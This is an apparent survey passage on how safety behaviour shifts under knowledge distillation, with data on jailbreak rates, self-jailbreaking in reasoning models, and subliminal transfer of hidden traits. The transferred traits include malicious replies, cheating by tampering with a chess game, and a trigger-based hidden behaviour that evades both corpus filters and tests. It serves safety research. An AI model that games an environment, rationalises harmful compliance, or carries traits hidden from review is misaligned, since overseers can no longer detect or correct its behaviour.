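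Comparing a student before and after distillation shows the total change but not its cause. Researchers can find what the teacher contributed by fine-tuning a second copy of the student on the same prompts with answers from another source, and what the data contributed by training two copies in the same way on different corpora. Many safety studies of distillation include only the before-and-after comparison.

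### Harmless instructions in two formats

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small safety-trained models, each from a larger safety-trained model of the same family. The corpus was Dolly, a set of about 11,400 harmless instructions with reference answers. The loss gave equal weight to predicting the reference answers and matching the teacher's probabilities. They also included a copy trained without a teacher.

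The researchers trained some copies with the model's usual chat template and others with plain headings such as "Instruction" and "Response". They tested every copy with the chat template. The table gives attack success rates in percent on two sets of harmful requests. "Tuned" means fine-tuned on the reference answers alone.

| Student | Test | Original | Plain, tuned | Plain, distilled | Chat, tuned | Chat, distilled |
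|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 12.2 | 29.8 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 28.7 or 17.8 | 19.2 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 35.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

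*The study gives two different values for one of the Gemma results.*

With the chat template, distillation raised the rate in all six rows. But fine-tuning without a teacher raised it almost as much for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. In those cases the harm came from training on Dolly, and the teacher added no measurable harm.

Llama's HarmBench results are the main exception, since distillation gave rates about 17 points higher than fine-tuning in both formats. When the researchers used reverse KL instead of forward KL, the rates fell to 26.6% with the chat template and 12.6% with plain text, close to those for fine-tuning. The extra harm may be specific to forward KL or to those runs.

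The comparison isolates the effect of the chat template, because the instructions, answers and training method stayed the same. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals are tied to the chat markers, and that repeated training on helpful answers after those markers weakens the connection. In Gemma and Qwen, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original after training on plain text, but only 0.53 and 0.54 after training with the chat template.

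A simpler explanation is that training on plain text has less effect on how the model behaves in the chat format. Gemma's score for following instructions, based on overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.4 to 23.6 after training on plain text and to 30.2 after training with the chat template. The researchers reject this explanation because the Llama student distilled on plain text was less useful than the copy fine-tuned in chat format, yet gave more harmful answers. Their argument depends on the unusual HarmBench rate of 29.8%.

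Plain-text training also gave less protection when the researchers tested the students in plain text. Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was then 41.0%, compared with 19.9% for the original model, and Qwen's was 57.7%, compared with 44.9%. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the format, so a developer who trains on plain text should test the model in both formats.

Mixing the formats helped somewhat. With half of the examples in each format, Gemma scored 29.6 on instruction following, keeping nearly all the improvement, and its SORRY-Bench rate was 38.9% instead of 51.4%.

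The researchers also gave the student and teacher different templates. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but these figures suggest that the two templates have to match. A mismatch might also have limited how much the student learned, but the comparison can't show whether it did because it reports only safety scores.

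### Distilling refusals in several languages

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, found that adding harmful requests to a corpus that lacked them could make students less safe, even though the aim was to make them safer.

Researchers sent about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from the XSafety collection to OpenAI's o1-mini. They then trained three student models on its answers, using low-rank adapters for two epochs, or passes through the data. They tested the models on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts.

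The researchers then repeated the training on only the answers that another model had classified as simple refusals. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Student | Unsafe: original | Unsafe: all answers | Unsafe: simple refusals | Maths: original | Maths: all answers | Maths: simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
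| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen. Llama's rate ranged from 11.7% to 13.9% over four runs, so its apparent increase could be due to chance. But in three of those runs, its share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71% because it gave more irrelevant or malformed replies.

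Other ways of training did not remove the problem:

- **All weights instead of adapters:** Gemma's rate was 19.8%, close to the 21.6% with adapters.
- **Training length and learning rate:** Zhang and colleagues tried one to five epochs and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0002, and found no setting that improved safety overall.
- **Larger students:** The rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B.

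The effect on languages missing from the corpus also varied by model. In Swahili and Javanese, Qwen gave fewer malformed answers but more unsafe ones, while Llama's unsafe rate fell by about 3 points.

#### What may have caused the damage

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may have combined. The first is "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss a sensitive subject in detail. A classifier put 33% of o1-mini's answers in this group. In one example, a user asked whether Hitler had some good ideas. The teacher discussed motorways and employment but said they could not be separated from his crimes. The distilled Gemma copied the measured tone, said some of his ideas had resonated with part of the population, and included antisemitism in its list.

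The second proposed cause is that distillation amplifies the teacher's weaknesses. The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases what a model learned earlier.

The results for simple refusals support the first explanation but do not rule out others. Keeping only simple refusals also removed 2,734 answers that the classifier had put in neither group, including any in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request. It also made the corpus 43% smaller. Training on a random sample of the same size would have shown how much of the improvement came from having less data.

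The study did not test the second explanation directly. The drop in mathematics performance is consistent with the third, but performance dropped by a similar amount after training on simple refusals, when two of the students were safer than the originals. A student can therefore get worse at mathematics without losing its refusals.

The main experiment compares each student only with its untouched original, so it can't separate the effect of the teacher's answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The simple-refusal runs come closer to separating them because they used the same procedure with different data, and they show that the choice of answers matters a great deal. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test over-refusal, which training on nothing but short refusals could easily increase.

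### Students of reasoning models

Developers often train a smaller model on the long written reasoning of a stronger one. The best-known examples are the models DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared one of these with Llama 3.3 70B, the safety-trained model it was based on. The share of safe responses fell from 52.9% for Llama to 46.0% for the distilled model on a broad set of harmful requests, from 27.1% to 22.3% on requests for help with cyberattacks, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on requests to misuse a code interpreter. The distilled model was no better at answering harmless prompts with alarming wording. It fully answered 94.8% of 250 such prompts, compared with 96.8% for Llama.

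The loss could come from an unsafe teacher, a lack of refusals in the corpus, or fine-tuning itself. Zhou and colleagues had no control to separate these causes. The teacher is a plausible cause because R1 had not gone through extensive safety training, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes. But an unsafe teacher can't explain every such loss in reasoning models. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found similar losses in models trained only by reinforcement learning, which had no teacher's answers to copy.

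Yong and Bach tested models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. Attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and 60% to 95% for the versions trained for reasoning. In 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, the model complied after generating its own justification, for instance that someone asking how to steal credit card details was a security professional. The researchers call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal.

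One of the models, s1.1-7B, was trained on only 1,000 examples of reasoning about science, mathematics and puzzles. Yong and Bach searched those examples for phrases commonly used as excuses, such as "hypothetical" and "maybe the user", and found none. A reviewer screening the corpus for harmful content would have found nothing to remove.

Most other measurements also show that models become less safe after distillation for reasoning. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that models trained on its reasoning corpus were less safe than the original Qwen2.5 models, and that the corpus contained no safety data. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that models systematically lose safety after simple distillation for reasoning. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found mixed results. Six models distilled from R1 were 2.17 points worse than their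 originals at identifying risky content, but distillation partly reduced their rate of harmful answers.

### Adding safety examples to a reasoning corpus

To test a remedy, Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the same original model with the same settings, but added examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful or sensitive requests with careful reasoning about how to respond. With as few as 50 of these examples, about 5% of the combined corpus, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on science and mathematics tests. Since only the data changed, this is good evidence that the lack of safety examples mattered and that a model can be trained to reason without losing its refusals. The main evaluation did not include harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the added examples made the model refuse more of those too.

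Lee and colleagues did measure that drawback, though they added the safety data after the reasoning training instead of mixing it in. The table shows their results for two models distilled from R1. HarmBench scores are the percentage of answers that were harmful, and XSTest scores are the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Student | Safety data | HarmBench | XSTest | Reasoning average |
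|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 67.3 | 0.0 | 53.8 |
| 1.5B | Refusals with a fixed line of reasoning | 66.1 | 8.4 | 52.9 |
| 1.5B | SafeChain, written by R1 | 59.3 | 0.4 | 53.5 |
| 1.5B | STAR-1, written by a larger teacher | 62.8 | 1.2 | 52.2 |
| 1.5B | ThinkSafe, written by the student | 53.0 | 1.2 | 57.3 |
| 8B | None | 52.3 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| 8B | Refusals with a fixed line of reasoning | 32.4 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
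| 8B | SafeChain, written by R1 | 44.5 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| 8B | STAR-1, written by a larger teacher | 21.3 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| 8B | ThinkSafe, written by the student | 27.1 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

STAR-1 reduced the 8B model's harmful answers by 31 points, but worsened over-refusal by about 12 points and reasoning by about 3. It reduced the 1.5B model's harmful answers by less than 5 points. Fifty examples were enough for s1.1-7B, but these results show that even 1,000 may do little for another student model.

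Training on refusals with a fixed line of reasoning had the worst side effects, making the 8B model refuse half of the harmless requests. For ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues told the student model that a prompt was harmful and should be refused, then kept the answers a safety classifier accepted. When they removed the reasoning from these refusals, the 8B model's combined safety score worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%, and its reasoning average fell to 64.1%. On the smallest Qwen3 model, the same change slightly improved safety but still reduced reasoning.

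ThinkSafe and SafeChain used the same prompts and number of epochs, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the training answers. For Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful answers on the StrongReject test was 8.3% before training, 41.2% after SafeChain and 0.3% after ThinkSafe. Fine-tuning alone can't explain that gap. However, part of ThinkSafe's advantage may come from the measurement, because the researchers used versions of the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to filter the training answers and to judge the test results.

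Models benefit from training on answers they wrote themselves, which matches the findings on retraining compressed models. Answers from a similarly sized outside teacher did not provide the same benefit. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when it trained on safety answers from the 1.5B model distilled from R1.

If the student can't write good refusals, a developer can give the teacher better instructions. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared reasoning distilled directly from the teacher with reasoning the teacher wrote under more careful prompts. The more careful prompts led to a lower attack success rate in all four students tested.

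A developer building a reasoning corpus could start with about 5% safety examples that include full reasoning, and add harmless requests that sound alarming. The results for the 1.5B model are a reason to check each student model separately.

### When the student writes the answers

On-policy distillation keeps the student from copying the teacher's phrasing, but it still needs harmful prompts. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method to transfer safety to an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model from a teacher of the same size whose developers had included safety data in its pretraining. They then gave the student and an undistilled comparison model the same standard safety training.

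Further training on school mathematics raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 points for the student and 11.6 points for the comparison model. The student scored 48.2% on general ability tests, compared with 27.4% for the teacher. Shang and colleagues conclude that the transfer required both a safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy training. But their off-policy version, which trained on the teacher's answers, also used forward KL instead of reverse KL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training.

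The choice of loss can also cause over-refusal. Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. When the loss compared the two models' probabilities for whole answers, the student came to refuse nearly all of the harmless requests. When the loss compared their probabilities one token at a time, the student's refusal rates moved towards the teacher's on both kinds of request.

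The whole-answer loss favours openings after which the two models already agree. Strauss and colleagues show that it acts as if the teacher's probability for each opening were

*adjusted probability ∝ p(opening) × e^(−D)*

where D is the divergence between the two models over the rest of the answer. Refusals are short and formulaic, so D is small for them, while helpful answers can continue in many ways. Suppose the teacher refuses a harmless request with probability 0.175 and answers it with probability 0.825, and D is 0.5 after a refusal and 5 after an answer. The products are 0.106 and 0.0056, so the student learns from a teacher that seems to refuse 95% of the time. The prompts and the teacher were the same under both kinds of loss, which means that a good corpus alone would not have prevented the problem.

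With a suitable method, a student can avoid inheriting even extreme over-refusal from its teacher. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher altered to refuse almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students did not over-refuse on the same instructions. These were everyday requests, so the result is weaker evidence of how students would handle harmless requests with alarming wording.

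On-policy training also has weaknesses. *EOPSA* (2026) examines a common version in which the teacher is the same model with added instructions to refuse. If the student has already begun to comply, the teacher's guidance on later tokens breaks down. The added instructions also change the teacher's style, so the student partly learns to copy irrelevant wording.

It can also be slow. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B this way for 37.2 hours and got a combined safety score of 28.9% and a reasoning average of 45.7%. Training on their fixed set of self-written answers took about 3 hours, including generating the answers, and gave 29.7% and 44.0%.

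## Traits passed on through distillation data that does not show them

In the cases so far, students lost refusals mostly because of what their corpus contained or lacked, but a corpus can also pass on a trait that appears nowhere in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, trained only on those lists, then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often. They reported similar results when the data was code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful answers. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

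### How the experiment works

The steps below follow van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, who reran the animal experiment with the original code:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, usually with a system prompt such as "You love owls". Fine-tuning can serve the same purpose.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 short lists of numbers.
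3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers keep 10,000 of the rest as the corpus.
4. A fresh copy of the same original model trains on the corpus, without the teacher's system prompt.
5. The researchers ask this student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

A control student gets the same training, but on numbers that the model wrote without the owl prompt. Comparing the two students separates the effect of the trait from the effect of training on numbers.

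Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, ran the experiment with five animals and with a teacher prompted to be malicious.

| Teacher's trait | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Qwen2.5-7B: after | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Llama-3.1-8B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.0 | 17.8 |
| Cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
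| Whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Malicious | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

*Percentage of answers that showed the preference, or of replies classed as misaligned.*

Qwen gave misaligned replies 29.5% of the time after training on numbers alone, while Llama acquired only the preference for owls. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15.7 points for Qwen's preference for owls and 25.9 points for its preference for tigers, so a single run provides little evidence.

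The "before" columns describe the untrained model, not a control student, so the table can't rule out that training on any numbers does some harm. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original study, includes that control for a different unsafe behaviour, cheating in a chess environment where a model can win only by tampering with the game. The team made the teacher cheat by adding a steering vector, a fixed set of values, to its activations. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone does not explain the cheating.

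### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer should occur when teacher and student start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026) summarize the core of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a matrix that records how much each output on the training prompts moves when each weight moves slightly. Before the student has trained, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference then changes the student's weights by

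*student's step = η × JᵀJΔ*

where η is a small positive number. Multiplying this step by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

*Δ · (student's step) = η × ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0*

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher unless Δ had no effect on these outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some loss, Δ points in the direction that lowers that loss, so the student's step lowers it too. This argument holds whatever the prompts are about.

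In an invented example, a model has two weights, a and b, and its output on number prompts is 2a + b. Training on the trait raises the teacher's a by 0.1, which raises its output on numbers by 0.2. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights is then trained to match that output. With a learning rate η of 0.1, its step is 0.1 × 0.2 × (2, 1), so its b rises by 0.02 and its a by 0.04, which gives it part of the trait. In a student with unrelated starting weights, the trait might depend on a weight that doesn't affect the output on number prompts, or affects it in the opposite direction, so the same training could leave the trait unchanged or weaken it.

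The guarantee covers only one small step from identical weights, and it gives the direction of the movement but not its size. Real distillation takes many steps, and the student often learns from sampled and filtered text instead of the teacher's full outputs. The proof also applies only when the trait came from a change in the weights, whereas many of the experiments create it with a system prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for prompted teachers in which the prompt acts much like a steering vector. A student trained on a steered teacher's output learns a similar vector, even when the trait never shows in its answers.

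### From one step to a full training run

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the one-step argument holds over many steps. The teacher was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only on random noise, to match three extra outputs that have nothing to do with digits. It still recognised 55.3% of digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

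At 78% of the training steps, the update that matched the spare outputs also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. Removing this small shared component reduced accuracy to 10.1%, although the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the proposed mechanism caused the transfer in this network.

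But a trait may barely transfer even when the teacher and student start from the same initialization. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student only to match the teacher's outputs for digits. A very narrow network reached about 41% of the teacher's error rate, but convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up almost none. The digit outputs contained too little information about the change that caused the error.

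Liu and colleagues traced a similar accumulation in language models. They scored each number list by how much more likely the trait prompt makes it:

*preference gap = log P(list | trait prompt) − average log P(list | neutral prompts)*

For lists that the prompted teacher wrote, the average gap can't be negative, because it equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the gap for an individual list can be. A list's gap barely predicted the effect of one training step on that list, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When the researchers sorted the lists into ten groups and trained a student on each, the group's average gap correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with the student's movement towards the trait after 200 steps. Part of that difference is statistical, because group averages generally correlate better than single examples. But the result suggests that the signal is spread thinly over thousands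 of lists, so a reviewer could not find it by looking for individual bad examples.

### Attempts to reproduce the effect

Van der Weijden's team confirmed the animal result on Qwen2.5-7B and tried other traits, tasks and models. Qwen showed the largest effect, Gemma3-4B a smaller one and Ministral-8B almost none. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. It also became less likely to decline questions about politicians, which it had previously declined in 20% to 25% of replies. When the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, though, Qwen named the animal less often than the control did. Lists of chess moves transmitted the preferences more weakly than numbers did.

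In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found meaningful transfer of biases from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none for a more complex statement such as "AI is superior to humans". Teachers they steered directly passed on biases more reliably.

Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that this transfer of traits comes from low-rank adapters. With 10,000 examples, transfer was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1. Liu and colleagues later transferred a preference for owls in that model, but little else.

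*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced the first of these patterns to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every adapter size, but the smallest adapters need a much higher one. With the rate tuned separately for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 different lists. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect, so the variety of the data mattered more than the number of training steps.

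Given these results, "artifact" is too strong a word. Even if the effect occurred only with adapters, it would still be a concern, since developers often use them. The multilingual study in the previous section, for example, trained adapters on about 28,000 answers.

Nief and colleagues also found that a Qwen student trained under its default system prompt chose the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the system prompt used in training, so their results don't address this finding. A test may therefore miss an acquired trait if it uses a different system prompt from the one used in training.

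### How much of a teacher's lost safety reaches the student

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured the transfer of a hidden trait that, unlike a favourite animal, is harmful: the loss of refusals. They weakened two teachers by subtracting the refusal direction from their activations at increasing strengths. Each teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers used an adapter to train a student from the same original model on the answers. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests, in percent.

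| Strength of steering | Llama 2: teacher | Llama 2: student | Qwen2.5: teacher | Qwen2.5: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The researchers express the result as a ratio:

*transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (steered teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)*

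At the strongest setting, Qwen's ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61, and Llama's is 0.32. The control students, trained on answers from the unsteered teachers, stayed within two points of those teachers, so ordinary fine-tuning on harmless answers explains almost none of the increase.

König and colleagues conclude that Llama has a sharp threshold, while Qwen's safety losses grow steadily. The difference between the models looks real. A Llama teacher that answered 45% of harmful requests produced a student that answered 5%, while a Qwen teacher that answered only 23% produced a student that answered 12%. The threshold is less certain, because the researchers tested no Llama teacher that answered between 45% and 94%, and the student's rate could rise gradually over that range.

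It is also unclear how hidden the signal was. The answers were ordinary prose, and the researchers removed only broken or repetitive ones. A teacher with weakened refusals may include fewer warnings, which a reader could notice. The study didn't train students on answers from teachers steered in random directions, so it can't show that the refusal direction in particular mattered. Prose answers do resemble a real distillation corpus more closely than lists of numbers do.

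### When teacher and student are unrelated

The theorem does not cover teachers and students with different starting weights, and most experiments with such pairs find little transfer. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on number lists from their own model and from one another. To favour transfer, they chose the quarter of each teacher's lists with the largest preference gap for the student. Students named the owl in 6.8% to 29.3% of answers when the lists came from their own model, and in 0.8% to 2.1% when they came from another model. Malicious replies reached 45.2% when Qwen learned from Qwen, but never exceeded 0.9% when the teacher and student were different models.

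Dubiński and colleagues found that a skill can also transfer through data that does not show it. They trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. In the best configuration, a Qwen student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task.

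Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) provide the main evidence against this limit in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small models that had only been pretrained, including several versions of Pythia-160M that differ in starting weights, training data order, or both. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they trained many students on number lists and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

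| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

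Every row has far more such students than chance would produce, so shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary. The typical gain between different models was small, but a few gains were large, up to 61 points when both starting weights and data order differed. Many of the strongest results came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text in general.

The limit looks weaker still when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including from one generation of Qwen to another. A few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did, whereas demonstrations of transfer through sampled text usually need tens of thousands of examples, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes.

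Part of this transfer came through the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which were included in the loss even though the texts contained no animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from those tokens stopped almost all transfer from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model.

Ordinary prose can also carry traits between model families. Feng and colleagues describe phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions, and filters remove every answer that seems to reveal it. Students from other families still acquire the preference. Later work found that human readers and language models could often identify subtle traces of it in the answers, so the transfer appears to result more from a failure of filtering than from a signal that only related models can pick up.

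### Countermeasures

The evidence conflicts on whether rewriting the corpus removes the signal that carries a trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. Liu and colleagues cite another in which transfer within the same model survived rewriting. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but 5% to 36% in OLMo. Shuffling also preserves these frequencies, so in some models it would leave much of the signal in place.

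Holding the student close to its original weights can strengthen the trait it acquires. Large adapters trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the trait, but they acquired it strongly when Feng and colleagues added standard penalties on the size of the weight changes. They suggest that the trait is a simple way to fit the data, and that such penalties favour simple solutions. Kitkana and Arora tried a penalty that restrains the student's outputs early in training and then fades, but it reduced digit recognition only from 55.3% to 49.0%.

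A more targeted control, from Liu and colleagues, has worked better. They first measure how the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers differ between the trait prompt and neutral prompts. During training they track the student's drift along that difference, and add a penalty only when it leaves an allowed range:

*total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (distance outside the range)²*

In Qwen, the targeted control reduced malicious replies from 29.5% to 6.4% and answers naming the owl from 30.7% to 1.7%, while changing accuracy on the number task by less than 0.2 points. When a general penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities was strong enough to suppress malicious replies as much, it lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The targeted control worked less well for dogs, which Qwen still named in 13.6% of answers, and it lowered Llama's accuracy by about 4 points in the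 animal experiments.

Its main weakness is that the developer has to name the trait in advance, so it could guard against a known concern, such as weaker refusals, but not against a trait nobody has thought of.

### What to check besides the corpus

When teacher and student share a base model, reading or filtering the corpus can't ensure that it won't pass on the teacher's traits. In the number experiments, traits passed on even though the filter left only digits and separators. Van der Weijden's team also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-preferring teacher's lists from control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

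The developer therefore needs to know the teacher's base model, any fine-tuning since, and the system prompt or steering in use when it wrote the answers. The developer also needs to know which model selected the examples. Feng and colleagues describe a method that passes on a preference by picking suitable pairs from an existing dataset, without generating any new text.

The concern about hidden traits is greatest when the teacher is a modified version of the student's own base model, such as someone else's fine-tune of the same Qwen model. It is weaker when the two models are unrelated and the student is trained only on the teacher's text, as when a Llama model was trained on output from DeepSeek's R1. Such a student can still become less likely to refuse harmful requests, for the reasons given in the previous section. In recovery training, the student already has most of the teacher's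 traits before training begins.

The teacher's behaviour needs to be checked as well as its origin. König's results suggest that testing only the student can miss an unsafe teacher, since the Llama teacher answered 45% of harmful requests but its student showed little of this behaviour. A teacher can also pass a test and still transmit a fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on its probabilities for number lists. The students replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with such names and to none of the others. A test with no women's names in its prompts would have missed the fault in both the teacher and the students.

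## Choosing what to merge and the data that tunes the merge

Unlike a distilled student, a merged model gets its behaviour directly from its parents' weights, so the person merging them may use no data. Data still affects the result, because the parents were trained on it and because people often use a small tuning set to choose how much of each parent to keep.

### Task vectors and weighted averages

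Most merging methods work with the change that fine-tuning made to a model. This change is called a task vector:

*τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)*

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, and the start is the model before fine-tuning. Task arithmetic adds several task vectors to the same starting model, each multiplied by a coefficient λ:

*θ(merged) = θ(start) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …*

Weighted averaging combines the parents' full weights instead:

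*θ(merged) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1*

Weighted averaging is task arithmetic with coefficients that add up to 1. Each parent is the starting model plus its own task vector, so the average equals θ(start) + w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.54 after training on mathematics and 0.47 after training on medicine. The task vectors contain +0.04 and −0.03 for that parameter. An equal average gives 0.505, and adding both vectors in full gives 0.51.

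A coefficient's effect on safety depends on the starting model. If that model is a safety-trained chat model, its weights θ(start) already encode refusal behavior, which each added task vector may disturb. If it is a pretrained model without safety training, the refusal behavior comes from one of the task vectors, so lowering that vector's coefficient removes part of the safety training.

Song and Zheng give a limit on how badly an equal average of two models can perform:

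*loss(average) ≤ ½ × (loss₁ + loss₂) + (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²*

The constant L limits how sharply the loss can curve. The last term is small for parents with a common ancestor. But the formula guarantees little about safety when only one parent is safe. Suppose the loss measures how badly a model predicts refusals after harmful requests, and the parents' losses are 0.2 and 3.0. Even if the last term were negligible, the formula would guarantee only that the merged model's loss is no higher than about 1.6.

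### TIES, DARE and spherical interpolation

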